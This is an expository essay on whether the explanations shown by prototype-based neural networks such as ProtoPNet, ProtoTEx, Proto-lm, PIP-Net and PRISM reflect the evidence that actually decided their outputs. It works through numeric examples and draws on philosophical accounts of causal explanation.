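# Explanations that show evidence other than what decided a model's output

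## How a model reaches a decision and how an explanation is chosen

Interpretability methods explain why a machine-learning model gave a particular output. Many present a short list of evidence, such as training images that resemble the input, regions of a photograph, words in a sentence, or internal signals that respond strongly. They usually rank the candidates for this list by similarity to the input or by strength. The model, however, multiplies the same signals by learned weights before combining them, so a weak signal with a large weight can affect the output more than a strong one. The evidence a person sees may therefore differ from the evidence the output depended on.

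In an invented example, a classifier sorts photographs of seabirds into terns and gulls by comparing them with three stored bird parts: a beak, a forked tail and a pair of pink legs. In one photograph, the beak matches most closely, with a similarity of 6, while the tail scores 3 and the legs score 2. The classifier outputs "tern", and the user sees a box around the bird's beak next to the stored beak. Most people would conclude that the classifier chose "tern" because of the beak. The full arithmetic follows.

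| Stored part | Similarity | Weight for tern | Points for tern | Weight for gull | Points for gull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 6 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Forked tail | 3 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pink legs | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Total | | | 9.0 | | 5.4 |

Without the beak, "tern" still outscores "gull" by 6.0 to 3.0, but without the tail, "gull" wins by 5.4 to 3.0. The tail, which the user never saw, therefore decided the model's output.

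A feature is any signal that a model computes from an input and can use later; here the features are the three matches. A feature's activation is how strongly it is present in a given input, so the beak has an activation of 6. To score a class, the last layer multiplies each feature's activation by a class weight, and the product is the feature's contribution to that class. The contributions add up to the class's logit, which is its total score before the model converts scores into probabilities. The logit is 9.0 for tern and 5.4 for gull. The margin is the predicted class's logit minus a rival's, here 3.6. The beak supplies a third of the tern logit but only 0.6 of the 3.6 margin, because it adds almost as much to the gull logit.

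Removing a feature is called ablation, a term that also covers replacing the feature's value with another. The choice of replacement can change the answer. Suppose the forked tail scores 1.5 on an average photograph, and a researcher uses that value instead of zero. Tern now gets 6.0 points against 5.4, so the label doesn't change. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys methods that divide the credit for an output among the parts of the input. Sarpong and Commey list zeros, the average of the data and samples from the training set as common reference values, and they trace many disagreements between methods to such choices, which users rarely see.

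### From photograph to class score

ProtoPNet (prototypical part network) does the same kind of sum on real photographs. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) trained it to recognise 200 species of bird. Most later prototype networks for images are based on it.

The first stage is an encoder, an ordinary convolutional network that reduces a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels to a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each of these 49 cells, or patches, holds a vector that describes roughly one region of the photograph. The vector has 128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on the version.

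The network then compares every patch with every prototype. A prototype is a learned reference vector of the same length as a patch vector, and ProtoPNet has ten for each species, or 2,000 in all. If d is the ordinary straight-line distance between a patch vector and a prototype, their similarity is

similarity = log( (d² + 1) / (d² + ε) )

where ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite when the two vectors coincide. The score falls steeply with distance. With ε at 0.0001, for instance, a perfect match scores about 9.2, a squared distance of 0.01 gives 4.6, and a squared distance of 1 gives only 0.7. The score never quite reaches zero, so even a prototype with no visible counterpart in the photograph has a small activation. It also follows that an ablation which sets an activation to exactly zero uses a value that no real image produces.

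Each prototype now has 49 similarity scores, one per patch. The network keeps the highest and discards the rest:

activation of prototype j = the maximum, over all patches, of its similarity to prototype j

This number records how well the best patch matches. It carries no information about whether a second patch matched nearly as well, and none about which species the match favours. That information sits in the last layer, which computes one weighted sum per species:

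logit of class c = the sum, over all prototypes j, of (weight of j for class c) × (activation of j)

The layer has no constant term, so the contributions add up to the logit. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities without changing their order, so the model predicts the species with the highest logit.

At the start of training, Chen and colleagues set the class weight between a prototype and its own species to 1, and to −0.5 for every other species, so that a match with a cardinal's head counts against the other 199. They hold these values fixed while they train the encoder and prototypes. They then adjust the weights, with a penalty that pushes those for other species towards zero. A trained ProtoPNet therefore usually has weights close to 1 for a prototype's own species, as Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026) also note in *Beyond L2*. The weights in the seabird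 example vary much more.

Chen and colleagues print part of the calculation for a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker. The bird's head matches a prototype of that species with an activation of 6.499, which is multiplied by a weight of 1.180 to contribute 7.669 to the species' logit. The wing contributes 4.950 (4.392 × 1.127) and a third match contributes 4.310 (3.890 × 1.108). The complete logit is 32.736, against 16.886 for the red-cockaded woodpecker, a margin of 15.850. Because the weights are so similar, ranking the three matches by activation or by contribution gives the same order. But together they contribute 16.929, barely more than the red-cockaded woodpecker's complete logit, so a user who saw only these three would miss about half of the evidence for the prediction.

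### How the display is made

A selection rule, not this arithmetic, determines which features an explanation method shows the user. According to Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, ProtoPNet returns the k prototypes with the highest activation, where k is an arbitrary number fixed in advance. This rule uses the output of the prototype layer but not the class weights.

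Other rules are just as easy to compute. In the seabird example, ranking by activation puts the beak first, while ranking by contribution to "tern" puts the tail first. Ranking by the size of the effect on the margin, in either direction, puts the tail first (+6.0), the pink legs second (−3.0, as evidence against the prediction) and the beak last (+0.6). The woodpecker calculation lists the prototypes one species at a time, with activation, weight and contribution side by side. The architecture therefore allows a display to show the numbers that determined the class, but the designer decides whether it does.

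A prototype is a vector, so it must be turned into a picture before a user can see it. During training, Chen and colleagues replace each prototype with the vector of the nearest patch from a training image of the same species, a step they call projection. Each prototype then corresponds exactly to one patch of one known photograph. To draw the prototype, they enlarge the 7 by 7 map of similarity scores to the size of that photograph and cut out the smallest rectangle containing all pixels with values at or above the 95th percentile. The resulting picture is only an illustration for the user, since the last layer uses only the activations.

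### Faithfulness and plausibility

The box around the tern's beak will mislead the user, even though every number behind it is correct and the beak really is the best match. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, a distinction that most later work on language and vision models has adopted. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation "reflects the true reasoning process of the model", and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. The beak is a plausible reason because birdwatchers do tell seabirds apart by their beaks, but it is a poor account of this particular decision.

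An explanation can be convincing or faithful to the model's reasoning without being both. Jacovi and Goldberg mention systems that attach a text generator to a classifier and train the generator on explanations written by people. The generated explanations will sound right, but nothing ensures that they reflect the classifier's calculation. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who receives a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes to be the model's reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

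Testing whether explanations help people does not measure faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg show with a hypothetical system that highlights words in a text. The system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the odd ones, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would have no connection with how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg also exclude human ratings of quality from any test of faithfulness, because a person who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation.

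They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation is shorter than the computation it explains, so it loses information, and someone who looks hard enough can nearly always find an input on which the two differ. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. That seems right for prototype displays too, since the three woodpecker rows are incomplete but much more faithful than the box around the tern's beak.

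The phrase "the true reasoning process" is vague for most networks, and Jacovi and Goldberg found no standard definition of it. Its meaning is unusually clear for the final step of a prototype network. *Bridging the Faithfulness Gap in Prototypical Models* (Koulogeorge, Xie and colleagues, 2025), which studies prototype networks for text, defines the reasoning as the similarities to the prototypes combined with the class weights, because each logit is the sum of their products. An explanation can then be checked against that sum. Koulogeorge and colleagues acknowledge that the definition does not cover the encoder, which remains as opaque as any deep network.

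### The promise of interpretability by design

Many researchers expected prototype networks to avoid the problem. The best-known argument for this comes from Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, which criticizes post-hoc explanation, the use of a second model to explain the outputs of a first. Rudin argues that if the second model were completely faithful, it would equal the first, and nobody would need the first. The second model must therefore be wrong somewhere, and if it agrees with the original 90 percent of the time, it is wrong the other 10 percent. Even a second model that matched every output could rely on different evidence. Rudin describes a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Because both correlate with race, an explanation model could reproduce its predictions with a rule about race that the original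 never uses.

Rudin proposes building models whose form people can follow from the start, so that the explanation is the computation itself. Rudin's example from computer vision is ProtoPNet, which Rudin helped develop. Chen and colleagues also say that the network uses its explanations while classifying, rather than having them constructed afterwards. Later designs have tried to make the sums easier to read. The network in *PIP-Net* (2023), for example, has no negative class weights, so a match never counts against a class.

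*This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 papers on such models and gives three reasons why people regard ProtoPNet as inherently interpretable: the decision layer is a simple linear model, the decision rests solely on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The first two are sound within limits. Anyone with the activations and the class weights can recompute every logit exactly, which a user of a post-hoc method cannot do. But this supports only the faithfulness of the full scoring sheet. Rudin's description of ProtoPNet's explanations includes the weighted similarities along with the prototypes, and a display of the few closest matches leaves the weights out. Such a display summarizes the model, and Rudin's argument about post-hoc explanations applies to it with little change. Because the display is not identical to the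 computation, it can be wrong somewhere.

The third reason has to be tested empirically, because the architecture cannot guarantee it. Jacovi and Goldberg had already warned that inherent interpretability is only a claim until someone verifies it, and they wanted models claimed to have it to face the same tests as post-hoc methods. Their precedent was attention weights, the numbers by which many language models mix information from different words. Researchers had treated these weights as inherently interpretable until several studies cast doubt on their faithfulness.

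### Where a mismatch can enter

The most direct way an explanation can misrepresent a decision is by showing the wrong features. For example, it may rank prototypes by similarity to the input when, after weighting, a different prototype contributes most to the output. An explanation can also show the right features but too few of them. If it always shows a fixed number of matches, k, that number does not depend on how many matches the decision rests on, and images with different predictions can have the same explanation.

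The picture or text used to represent a feature may mislead even when the feature affected the output. Inputs that look different to people can produce vectors that are close together in the encoder's output. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) added noise too faint for a person to notice, which moved a ProtoPNet's match for a bird's head onto its stomach while the predicted species stayed correct. In text networks that skip the projection step, the displayed passage comes from the nearest training example, which is not used to compute the output.

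Finally, the model may do more computation after the point the display comes from. In ProtoPNet, each logit is just a weighted sum of the activations, which a reader with the weights can compute by hand. A heatmap or an internal feature from the middle of a deep network may have dozens of layers after it, and any of them can amplify the signal, cancel it or multiply it by zero.

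## Showing the most similar prototypes when weights choose the class

ProtoPNet's woodpecker calculation shows the class weights next to the similarities. Two later networks that classify text have a similar last layer, but their explanations leave out the weights and list only the prototypes closest to the input. Koulogeorge and three colleagues pointed out this flaw in 2025. Three of the four had earlier developed one of these networks.

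### Two text classifiers that rank by closeness

Das, Gupta and colleagues (2022) built the earlier network, ProtoTEx, to detect propaganda in sentences from news articles. A language model turns a sentence into a vector, and the network measures that vector's distance to each of 20 prototypes. A linear layer like ProtoPNet's then turns the distances into class scores. Das and colleagues set the layer's constant term to zero so that all information would have to pass through the prototypes.

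To explain a prediction, they rank the prototypes by closeness to the sentence and show the training sentence nearest to each of the top prototypes (the top five in their user study). They describe these prototypes as the most influential. They also call the explanations "faithful by design" because a linear layer connects the prototypes directly to the prediction. That connection doesn't justify ranking prototypes by closeness alone, because a prototype's influence also depends on the layer's weights.

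In *Proto-lm*, Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2023) used many more prototypes, up to 1,400, and assigned an equal number to each class. The class weights start at the same values as in ProtoPNet. Xie and colleagues write that the "exact contribution of each prototype" to the output can be inspected, which is true for anyone who has the weights. But participants in their user study saw the five prototypes most similar to the text, without weights.

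Koulogeorge and colleagues object that both networks rank their prototypes by only half of the calculation that produces the class scores.

### One prediction, three rankings

Suppose a network chooses between classes A and B using three prototypes.

| Prototype | Similarity | Weight for A | Points for A | Weight for B | Points for B | Effect on margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.3 | 0.27 | −0.09 |
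| 2 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.90 | 1.4 | 0.84 | +0.06 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.05 | +0.55 |
| Total | | | 1.68 | | 1.16 | +0.52 |

The network chooses A, by 1.68 to 1.16. Prototype 1 has the highest similarity, but it contributes least to A and slightly favours B. Prototype 2 contributes most to A, at 0.90 points. Prototype 3 increases A's margin over B the most, because it adds 0.60 to A and almost nothing to B. Ranking by similarity, contribution or margin therefore puts a different prototype first each time, whereas in the seabird example the forked tail came first by both contribution and margin.

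Ablation agrees with the margin column. Setting the similarity of prototype 1 to zero increases A's lead from 0.52 to 0.61. Without prototype 2, A still wins by 0.46. Without prototype 3, B wins by 1.11 to 1.08. B wins only if prototype 3 is removed almost completely, since A stays ahead as long as prototype 3's similarity is above about 0.03.

Ranking two prototypes by similarity and by contribution gives opposite orders only if their weights differ by a larger factor than their similarities. Prototype 1 is 1.5 times as similar to the input as prototype 2, but prototype 2 has 7.5 times the weight for A, so prototype 2 contributes more to A. In the woodpecker calculation, the weights were too similar to change the order. The risk of showing the wrong prototypes therefore grows as training spreads the weights apart. This risk is probably higher for ProtoTEx than for Proto-lm or ProtoPNet,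 because ProtoTEx learns its weights freely and doesn't assign prototypes to classes beforehand.

### How often the rankings differ

Nobody seems to have measured how often the closest prototype differs from the one that contributes most. Koulogeorge and colleagues give no figure in their paper or its appendices, and illustrate the problem with a schematic drawing and one trained network. In an appendix, they explain that no existing faithfulness metric applies to explanations made of whole prototypes, but counting disagreements doesn't require one. Anyone with a trained network could list the closest prototypes and the largest contributors for every text in a test set, then compare the two lists. The selection rule can name the wrong prototype, but it is not yet known whether it does so for one prediction in two or one in a hundred.

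Later descriptions also leave it unclear whether ProtoPNet has the same flaw. Soria and colleagues describe its explanation as the few prototypes with the highest activation, whereas *PIP-Net* describes it as all the prototypes with their weighted similarity scores. Both have some basis in the original paper. Chen and colleagues print the scoring sheet when they explain a classification. When they examine how the encoder arranges images, they print the three prototypes nearest to a photograph of a Florida jay and the three nearest to one of a cardinal.

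Those six prototypes all belong to the correct species. But all three for the jay are wings and all three for the cardinal are heads, so a user who saw only these lists would learn about only one part of each bird. Koulogeorge and colleagues say they tested no image networks because they knew of none with unfaithful explanations. That view is fair for the scoring sheet, but not for a display that shows only the closest matches.

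User studies would probably not reveal the problem. Xie and colleagues asked workers to guess the network's output from the five most similar prototypes. They guessed correctly for 90 percent of film-review excerpts and 92 percent of question-and-sentence pairs, compared with 42.3 and 48.7 percent when the prototypes were random. But the sample questionnaire shows each matched review's sentiment beside it, and all five matches are positive. A worker could guess "positive" from those labels without knowing which match, if any, had much weight. Das and colleagues found a smaller benefit, with people guessing the output correctly 50 percent of the time from the closest examples and 43.3 percent from random ones.

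### Ranking by contribution and removing negative weights

To fix how prototypes are selected for an explanation, Koulogeorge and colleagues propose two rules. The explanation must show the k prototypes with the largest products of weight and similarity for the predicted class, and the last layer must not contain negative weights.

The second rule is needed because a network with negative weights can choose a class by ruling out the others. Suppose a classifier sorts film reviews into positive, neutral and negative, using one prototype for praise and one for complaint. A review that praises the acting but complains about the plot has a similarity of 0.6 to the praise prototype and 0.8 to the complaint prototype.

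| Class | Weight of praise | Weight of complaint | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.90 |
| Neutral | 0 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Negative | −1.5 | 0.5 | −0.50 |

"Neutral" wins with almost no support because the complaint lowers the score for "positive" and the praise lowers the score for "negative". A list of contributions to "neutral" would contain a single entry, worth 0.08 points, and would leave out the praise. Koulogeorge and colleagues show a real case in a ProtoTEx network that has five prototypes and grades film reviews on a five-step scale. Its negative weights make it unclear which prototype contributed most, even to a reader who takes the weights into account.

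Chen and colleagues had already tried to limit such reasoning in ProtoPNet by pushing the weights for other species towards zero. Das and colleagues faced a different form of it, because sentences without propaganda have no distinctive wording in common. A network whose prototypes all represent propaganda can recognize these sentences only by their distance from those prototypes, so Das and colleagues gave the "no propaganda" class its own prototype. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, averaged 0.75 across the two classes for this network and 0.62 for a simpler version without the extra prototype, but the two networks were also trained differently.

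Forbidding negative weights makes the list of contributions easier to read, but it doesn't stop a network from ruling classes out. Adding the same number to a prototype's weight for every class raises every logit by the same amount, so the margins and the softmax probabilities don't change. Adding 1.5 to all six weights in the film-review table removes the negative numbers and changes the scores to 1.20, 2.18 and 1.60. "Neutral" still wins by 0.98 over "positive" and 0.58 over "negative". Praise and complaint now both appear to support "neutral", though the network makes the same decisions as before.

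The same trick turns any network with a linear last layer followed by softmax into one without negative weights that gives identical probabilities for every input. The rule therefore changes how the evidence is recorded, and a reader of the new record could easily miss that the network chose "neutral" by elimination.

### What the repair costs in accuracy

Ranking prototypes differently can't affect accuracy, because the ranking happens after the network has made its prediction. Any loss of accuracy must come from changing the network. Koulogeorge and colleagues change it in two ways. They remove the negative weights, and they replace each prototype with the vector of a real training text. The second change concerns how the explanation represents a prototype rather than which one it selects. They report accuracy only for the two changes combined.

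On average, accuracy rose by 0.72 points for Proto-lm and fell by 2.94 points for ProtoTEx. It rose by 0.64 points for ProtoPatient, a network designed to predict diagnoses from clinical notes. ProtoPatient has one prototype per class and no learned class weights, so its result reflects only the replacement of the prototypes, not the selection repair.

The ProtoTEx results vary widely with the language model that encodes the text, which the average does not show. The following figures are percentages of correct answers on two tasks, each with two possible answers. In QNLI, the network decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and in RTE, whether one text follows from another.

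| Language model in ProtoTEx | QNLI, original | QNLI, repaired | RTE, original | RTE, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 90.3 | 82.0 | 66.7 | 53.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 92.3 | 83.5 | 60.0 | 52.7 |
| BART-large | 93.2 | 88.9 | 77.6 | 63.1 |
| ELECTRA | 92.2 | 92.3 | 73.2 | 72.2 |
| Llama-2-7b | 93.6 | 93.5 | 81.0 | 81.3 |

With BERT-base, the repaired network loses 8.3 points on QNLI and 13.7 on RTE, where it is barely better than guessing. BART-large loses even more on RTE, 14.5 points. With ELECTRA and Llama-2, the repair barely lowers the scores. Koulogeorge and colleagues describe the overall reductions as minor, which is reasonable for most of their results but not for these drops with BERT-base and BART-large.

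They suspect that replacing the prototypes caused the losses. Because ProtoTEx doesn't assign prototypes to classes, the nearest training text may belong to a different class from the one the prototype represented. The existence of the twin network supports their guess, because a last layer without negative weights can represent every decision that an unrestricted one can. The restriction alone therefore doesn't force accuracy down, though it may make training harder. Only an experiment that applied the two changes separately could settle the question.

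The repaired ranking can also mislead users of ProtoTEx. As Koulogeorge and colleagues note in an appendix, the network's last layer takes raw distances, not similarities, so larger numbers mean the text is farther from the prototype. If two prototypes have the same positive weight, the product of weight and distance is larger for the more distant one. The rule as written would rank that prototype first, and a user would naturally assume that the text resembled it. The product would correctly account for the class score, but the display would need to make clear that it measures dissimilarity.

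### What ranking by contribution can still miss

The network with classes A and B already satisfies the rule against negative weights. Ranking by contribution replaces prototype 1 with prototype 2. This is an improvement because prototype 2 supplies more than half of A's points. But prototype 2 also gives B 0.84 points, so it hardly distinguishes the two classes. If the explanation shows only one prototype, the user still won't see prototype 3, which accounts for more than all of A's lead.

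The ranking can also change without any change in the network's behaviour. Suppose someone adds 1.0 to the weight of prototype 1 for both classes. Its contribution to A rises from 0.18 to 1.08, which moves it from last place to first. The logits become 2.58 and 2.06, so the margin remains 0.52. The original and modified networks give the same class probabilities for every input, and each prototype has the same effect on the margin in both. Yet the repaired rule identifies prototype 2 as the main evidence in the original network and prototype 1 in the modified one.

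Contribution to a single class is a limited measure because it partly reflects amounts that every class receives, which cancel out when the network compares classes. Ranking by margin avoids this problem but requires choosing a rival class. With 200 bird species, each prediction has 199 margins, and a feature that separates a tern from a gull may not separate it from another tern. A display could use the runner-up as the default rival or show the contributions for several classes side by side.

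### Newer designs that show the weights

When classes share prototypes, the largest contribution to one class's score is more likely to raise another class's score too. *PIP-Net* allows such sharing but keeps the scoring sheet short. The network calculates a presence score between 0 and 1 for each prototype. Training pushes these scores towards 0 or 1, so a prototype usually counts as either present or absent. To score a class, the network multiplies each presence score by that class's weight, which is zero or more, and adds up the products.

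More than 99 percent of the weights are zero. On the 200 bird species, the version with the more accurate encoder has 495 prototypes, but an average prediction uses only about ten across all classes and about four for the predicted class. Users can therefore look at every relevant match instead of relying on a ranking. This version classifies 84.3 percent of the photographs correctly, compared with 79.2 percent for ProtoPNet in the same table.

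Non-negative weights are also a more reliable sign of support for a class in *PIP-Net* than in the repaired text networks. *PIP-Net* classifies new photographs using the class scores directly, without softmax, and can abstain if all of them are near zero. Adding a constant to a prototype's weights would raise those scores and interfere with abstaining. It would also create more non-zero weights, which the training method discourages. Because a class with no matching parts gets no points, evidence against other classes can't easily appear as support for it.

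The count of about ten prototypes includes only those with a presence score above 0.1. This threshold ignores the weights, although a prototype below it can contribute at most a tenth of its weight. The shorter list of about four covers only the predicted class, so a user would also need the other six or so to find out why the runner-up lost.

An explanation can also state the contribution directly. *Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks* (2026) describes a network for data with several layers, or channels, such as different measurements of the same place. In a test with images of digits, the relevant digit was in the second channel for even-numbered classes and in the third for odd-numbered ones, and the first channel was irrelevant. The explanation of one prediction identifies a "2" in the second channel as the match that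 contributed most to the result. A chart of all the weights shows large values mainly in the correct channels and values near zero in the irrelevant ones. The researchers knew where the evidence was, so they could check the weights against it, which is rarely possible with photographs of birds.

Some recent work still ranks prototypes by similarity. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (2026) presents XSEC, a classifier whose training shrinks the weights between prototypes and unrelated classes towards zero, but its sample explanation starts from the two highest similarity scores. Ranking by similarity gives the same order as ranking by contribution if the prototypes shown belong to the predicted class and have nearly equal weights, so a designer who wants to rank by similarity should check both conditions.

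Even a complete list of prototypes may not account for the whole class score. *Beyond Patches* (Alehdaghi, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) describes an image classifier that recognizes recurring parts such as headlights and wings. Its last layer computes each class score by adding the weighted matches with these parts, a weighted signal from the rest of the image, and a constant. An explanation that mentions only the parts leaves out the other two terms, either of which could decide the class when scores are close.

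### Prototypes in a language model

Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, make the leftover part visible. Their architecture, PRISM, applies prototypes to models that predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Ley and colleagues trained versions with up to 1.6 billion parameters on up to 50 billion tokens. At each position, the model compares its final internal vector z with thousands of prototypes and keeps those with the highest cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The largest version keeps 32 out of 16,384. The scores for all possible next tokens are then

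logits = W r + the sum, over the active prototypes, of a × (W p)

where p is a prototype, a is its similarity to z, and W is the matrix that turns an internal vector into token scores. The residual r is whatever remains of z after subtracting the active prototypes, each multiplied by its similarity. The product W p works like a column of class weights, with one number for each token in the vocabulary. The similarities are never negative, but the entries of W p can be, so a prototype may support one token and count against another.

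Ley and colleagues give an example in which the model must predict the next word in a children's story, after a passage about fixing something broken "with a little". The prototype that contributes most to "bit" responds to common phrases. Others, associated with practical help and social support, favour "help", and another favours "love" and "care". The display names four of the 16 active prototypes and gives each one's contribution to several candidate words, so a reader can see what supports "help" and "bit" and what separates them. It combines the other 12 prototypes with the residual in a single column.

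PRISM chooses its active prototypes by similarity, as ProtoTEx does, but it splits the score into a term for those prototypes and a residual for whatever they miss. Under its formula, however, the two terms always add up to W z, which an ordinary language model would calculate from the same vector. While the model is running normally, the prototypes describe the output without altering it, and a different set of prototypes would divide the same logits differently.

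The division is informative only if the residual is small, and Ley and colleagues train the model to keep it small. They also tested each part by removing it from a small version of the model with 1,024 prototypes. Removing the prototypes' part increased the prediction error (cross-entropy) from 1.25 to about 9.33, while removing the residual increased it to about 1.89. The prediction clearly depends mostly on the prototypes, but the residual matters too, because removing it nearly doubles the model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token.

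In another experiment, Ley and colleagues searched the largest version for prototypes associated with sexual content and found 86. While the model generated text, they subtracted five times each prototype's contribution from the logits. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average rating for sexual content fell from 0.668 to 0.154, and the rating for text quality barely changed. Subtracting each contribution once would have cancelled it, so most of the intervention pushed the model in the opposite direction. The result shows that contributions can be used to control the output, but for this reason it doesn't show how much the 86 prototypes had contributed to the original text.

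## Which features count as explanatory

Ranking features by similarity, contribution or margin doesn't settle how many of them belong in the explanation. Philosophers of science have the same difficulty with ordinary events, which have far more causes than anyone could list. Several have proposed tests for telling the causes that explain an event from its other causes. Anyone can apply these tests by hand to a small network, where all the arithmetic is visible.

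### Influence and difference-making

A factor can affect an outcome without deciding it. Strevens (2007), in *Mackie Remixed*, gives the example of a sultan who dies after drinking poisoned wine. A heavy bystander's gravity slightly alters the paths of the molecules in the fatal reaction, so the bystander has a causal influence on the death. But the sultan would have died even without the bystander, whereas the poison made the difference between dying and surviving.

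Whether a factor makes a difference depends on how precisely someone describes the outcome. If the bystander had been lighter, the sultan would have died very slightly differently, so the bystander's weight makes a difference to the death when it is described in full physical detail. Most influences become irrelevant only when the question is simply why the sultan died.

The same is true of a class score. The three-prototype network chose A over B by 1.68 to 1.16. The exact margin of 0.52 depends on all three similarities, because each prototype has a different weight for A than for B, but A's win may depend on fewer. The contrast is much greater in ProtoPNet, which has 2,000 prototypes whose similarity scores never quite reach zero. Every prototype with a non-zero weight for a species changes that species' logit, so a full account of the logit would list nearly all of them. Users mostly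 want to know why the network chose one species over another, and much of the list may not matter for that question.

### Removing one feature

One test for a cause compares what happened with what would have happened without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* traces this test to David Hume, who wrote in 1748 that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". David Lewis gave the best-known modern version in 1973. In its simplest form, c caused e if e would not have occurred without c. To apply it, one imagines a situation as similar as possible to the actual one, except that c doesn't occur, and checks whether e still does. This simple form gives the wrong answer when a backup cause would have produced e anyway, and Lewis later went well beyond it.

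For a prototype, "c doesn't occur" most naturally means a similarity of zero. In the earlier ablations, B wins only without prototype 3, by 1.11 to 1.08, so only prototype 3 passes.

James Woodward's 2003 account is also about what would have happened, but it sets stricter requirements for explanations. *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI* (Buijsman, 2022) recommends it for machine-learning models. For Woodward, a variable X is a cause of an outcome Y if some intervention on X would change Y. An intervention on X is a change to X that can affect Y only through X.

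An explanation consists of a generalization about how an outcome Y varies with X, plus the actual value of X. The generalization must be at least approximately true, yield the actual outcome for the actual value of X, and correctly yield a different outcome for at least one other value of X.

For the three-prototype network, such a generalization is easy to write down. A beats B whenever

1.1 × (similarity to prototype 3) + 0.1 × (similarity to prototype 2) > 0.1 × (similarity to prototype 1)

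Each number is the difference between a prototype's weights for A and B. With the other two similarities at their actual values, A wins if prototype 3's similarity is above about 0.03, and B wins otherwise. There is no similar rule for prototype 1, because raising its similarity from 0 to 1 only reduces A's lead from 0.61 to 0.51. The same change to prototype 2 increases the lead from 0.46 to 0.56.

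Buijsman argues that a single what-if statement explains little without a generalization. If a baseball breaks a window, the window would have survived on a sufficiently massive Earth, because the ball would have hit the ground first. Few people would find that enlightening unless they already knew how gravity affects a ball's path. In a similarly puzzling case, an image classifier labeled a dragonfly resting on a yellow shovel as a banana, but got the same picture right when the shovel was red or blue.

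Buijsman also cites an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues on a system that advised on insulin doses. Participants who saw two what-if cases for each decision were no better at identifying the deciding factor or predicting the system's advice than participants who saw no explanation. Participants who saw a rule were better at identifying the factor, but not at predicting the advice. A display that gives prototype 3's threshold is therefore probably more useful than one that only reports that B would have won without that prototype.

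### Keeping one feature and letting the others vary

John Mackie's account is based on what guarantees an outcome. *Causes and Conditions* (1965) considers a house fire that experts blame on a short-circuit. The short-circuit wasn't necessary, because an overturned oil stove could have started a fire too. It wasn't sufficient either, because nothing would have burned if there had been no flammable material nearby, or if a sprinkler had been in the right place. But the short-circuit, the flammable material and the lack of a sprinkler were enough together, and the other two would not have been enough without the short-circuit.

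Mackie calls this kind of cause an inus condition, an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of an *unnecessary* but *sufficient* condition. The full group of facts about the fire is a minimal sufficient set because it guarantees the result and every fact in it is needed for that guarantee.

Removing a fact from such a set differs from supposing that the fact is false. Strevens points out that removing gravity from a description of a cannonball's flight leaves the strength of gravity open, rather than describing a world without gravity. Lewis's test compares the actual case with one alternative, whereas Mackie's covers every value the missing fact might take.

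Suppose we know only that prototype 3 has a similarity of 0.5 and that the other two similarities are between 0 and 1. The worst case for A is a perfect match with prototype 1 and none with prototype 2, and A still wins by 0.55 − 0.10 = 0.45. Given the network's weights, the similarity to prototype 3 is therefore enough to guarantee the result. The similarities to prototypes 1 and 2 are not enough, because B could still win if prototype 3 were absent. Soria, Chihani and colleagues compute such guarantees for full-sized prototype networks.

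Strevens develops Mackie's idea into his kairetic account of explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, the procedure starts with premises that state all the causal influences on an event and together entail that it occurred. Each step of the deduction must mirror a real causal process. Strevens then removes every premise the conclusion doesn't need and weakens the others, as long as the conclusion still follows. The influences that remain are the difference-makers. If a cannonball of exactly 2 kg breaks a jar, for instance, Strevens would replace the exact weight with a range of 1 to 10 kg.

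For the three-prototype network, the initial premises are the three similarities, the six weights and the rule that the highest score wins. The explanation can omit the exact similarities of prototypes 1 and 2. It must include prototype 3's similarity, but "0.5" can become "above 0.091", the lowest threshold that guarantees A whatever the other two similarities are. The six weights can be replaced by three differences, one between each prototype's weights for A and B. Adding 1.0 to both of prototype 1's weights therefore leaves the explanation unchanged, although it moved prototype 1 from last to first in the ranking by contribution.

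### What an explanation may leave out

Omitting facts that made no difference can improve an explanation. Potochnik's *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations* gives the example of a cup of coffee that has cooled to 70 degrees Fahrenheit because it has stood for hours in a room at that temperature. By omitting how hot the coffee was at first and how it lost its heat, this explanation lets the listener know that any drink left there long enough would have reached the same temperature.

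A display can legitimately omit prototypes 1 and 2 for the same reason. A user who assumes any similarities between 0 and 1 for them will still arrive at A. If the display omits prototype 3 instead, the user can't tell whether A or B won. Yet a display of the two closest matches would omit prototype 3. It would accurately show the input's similarity to prototypes 1 and 2 without explaining why the model chose A over B.

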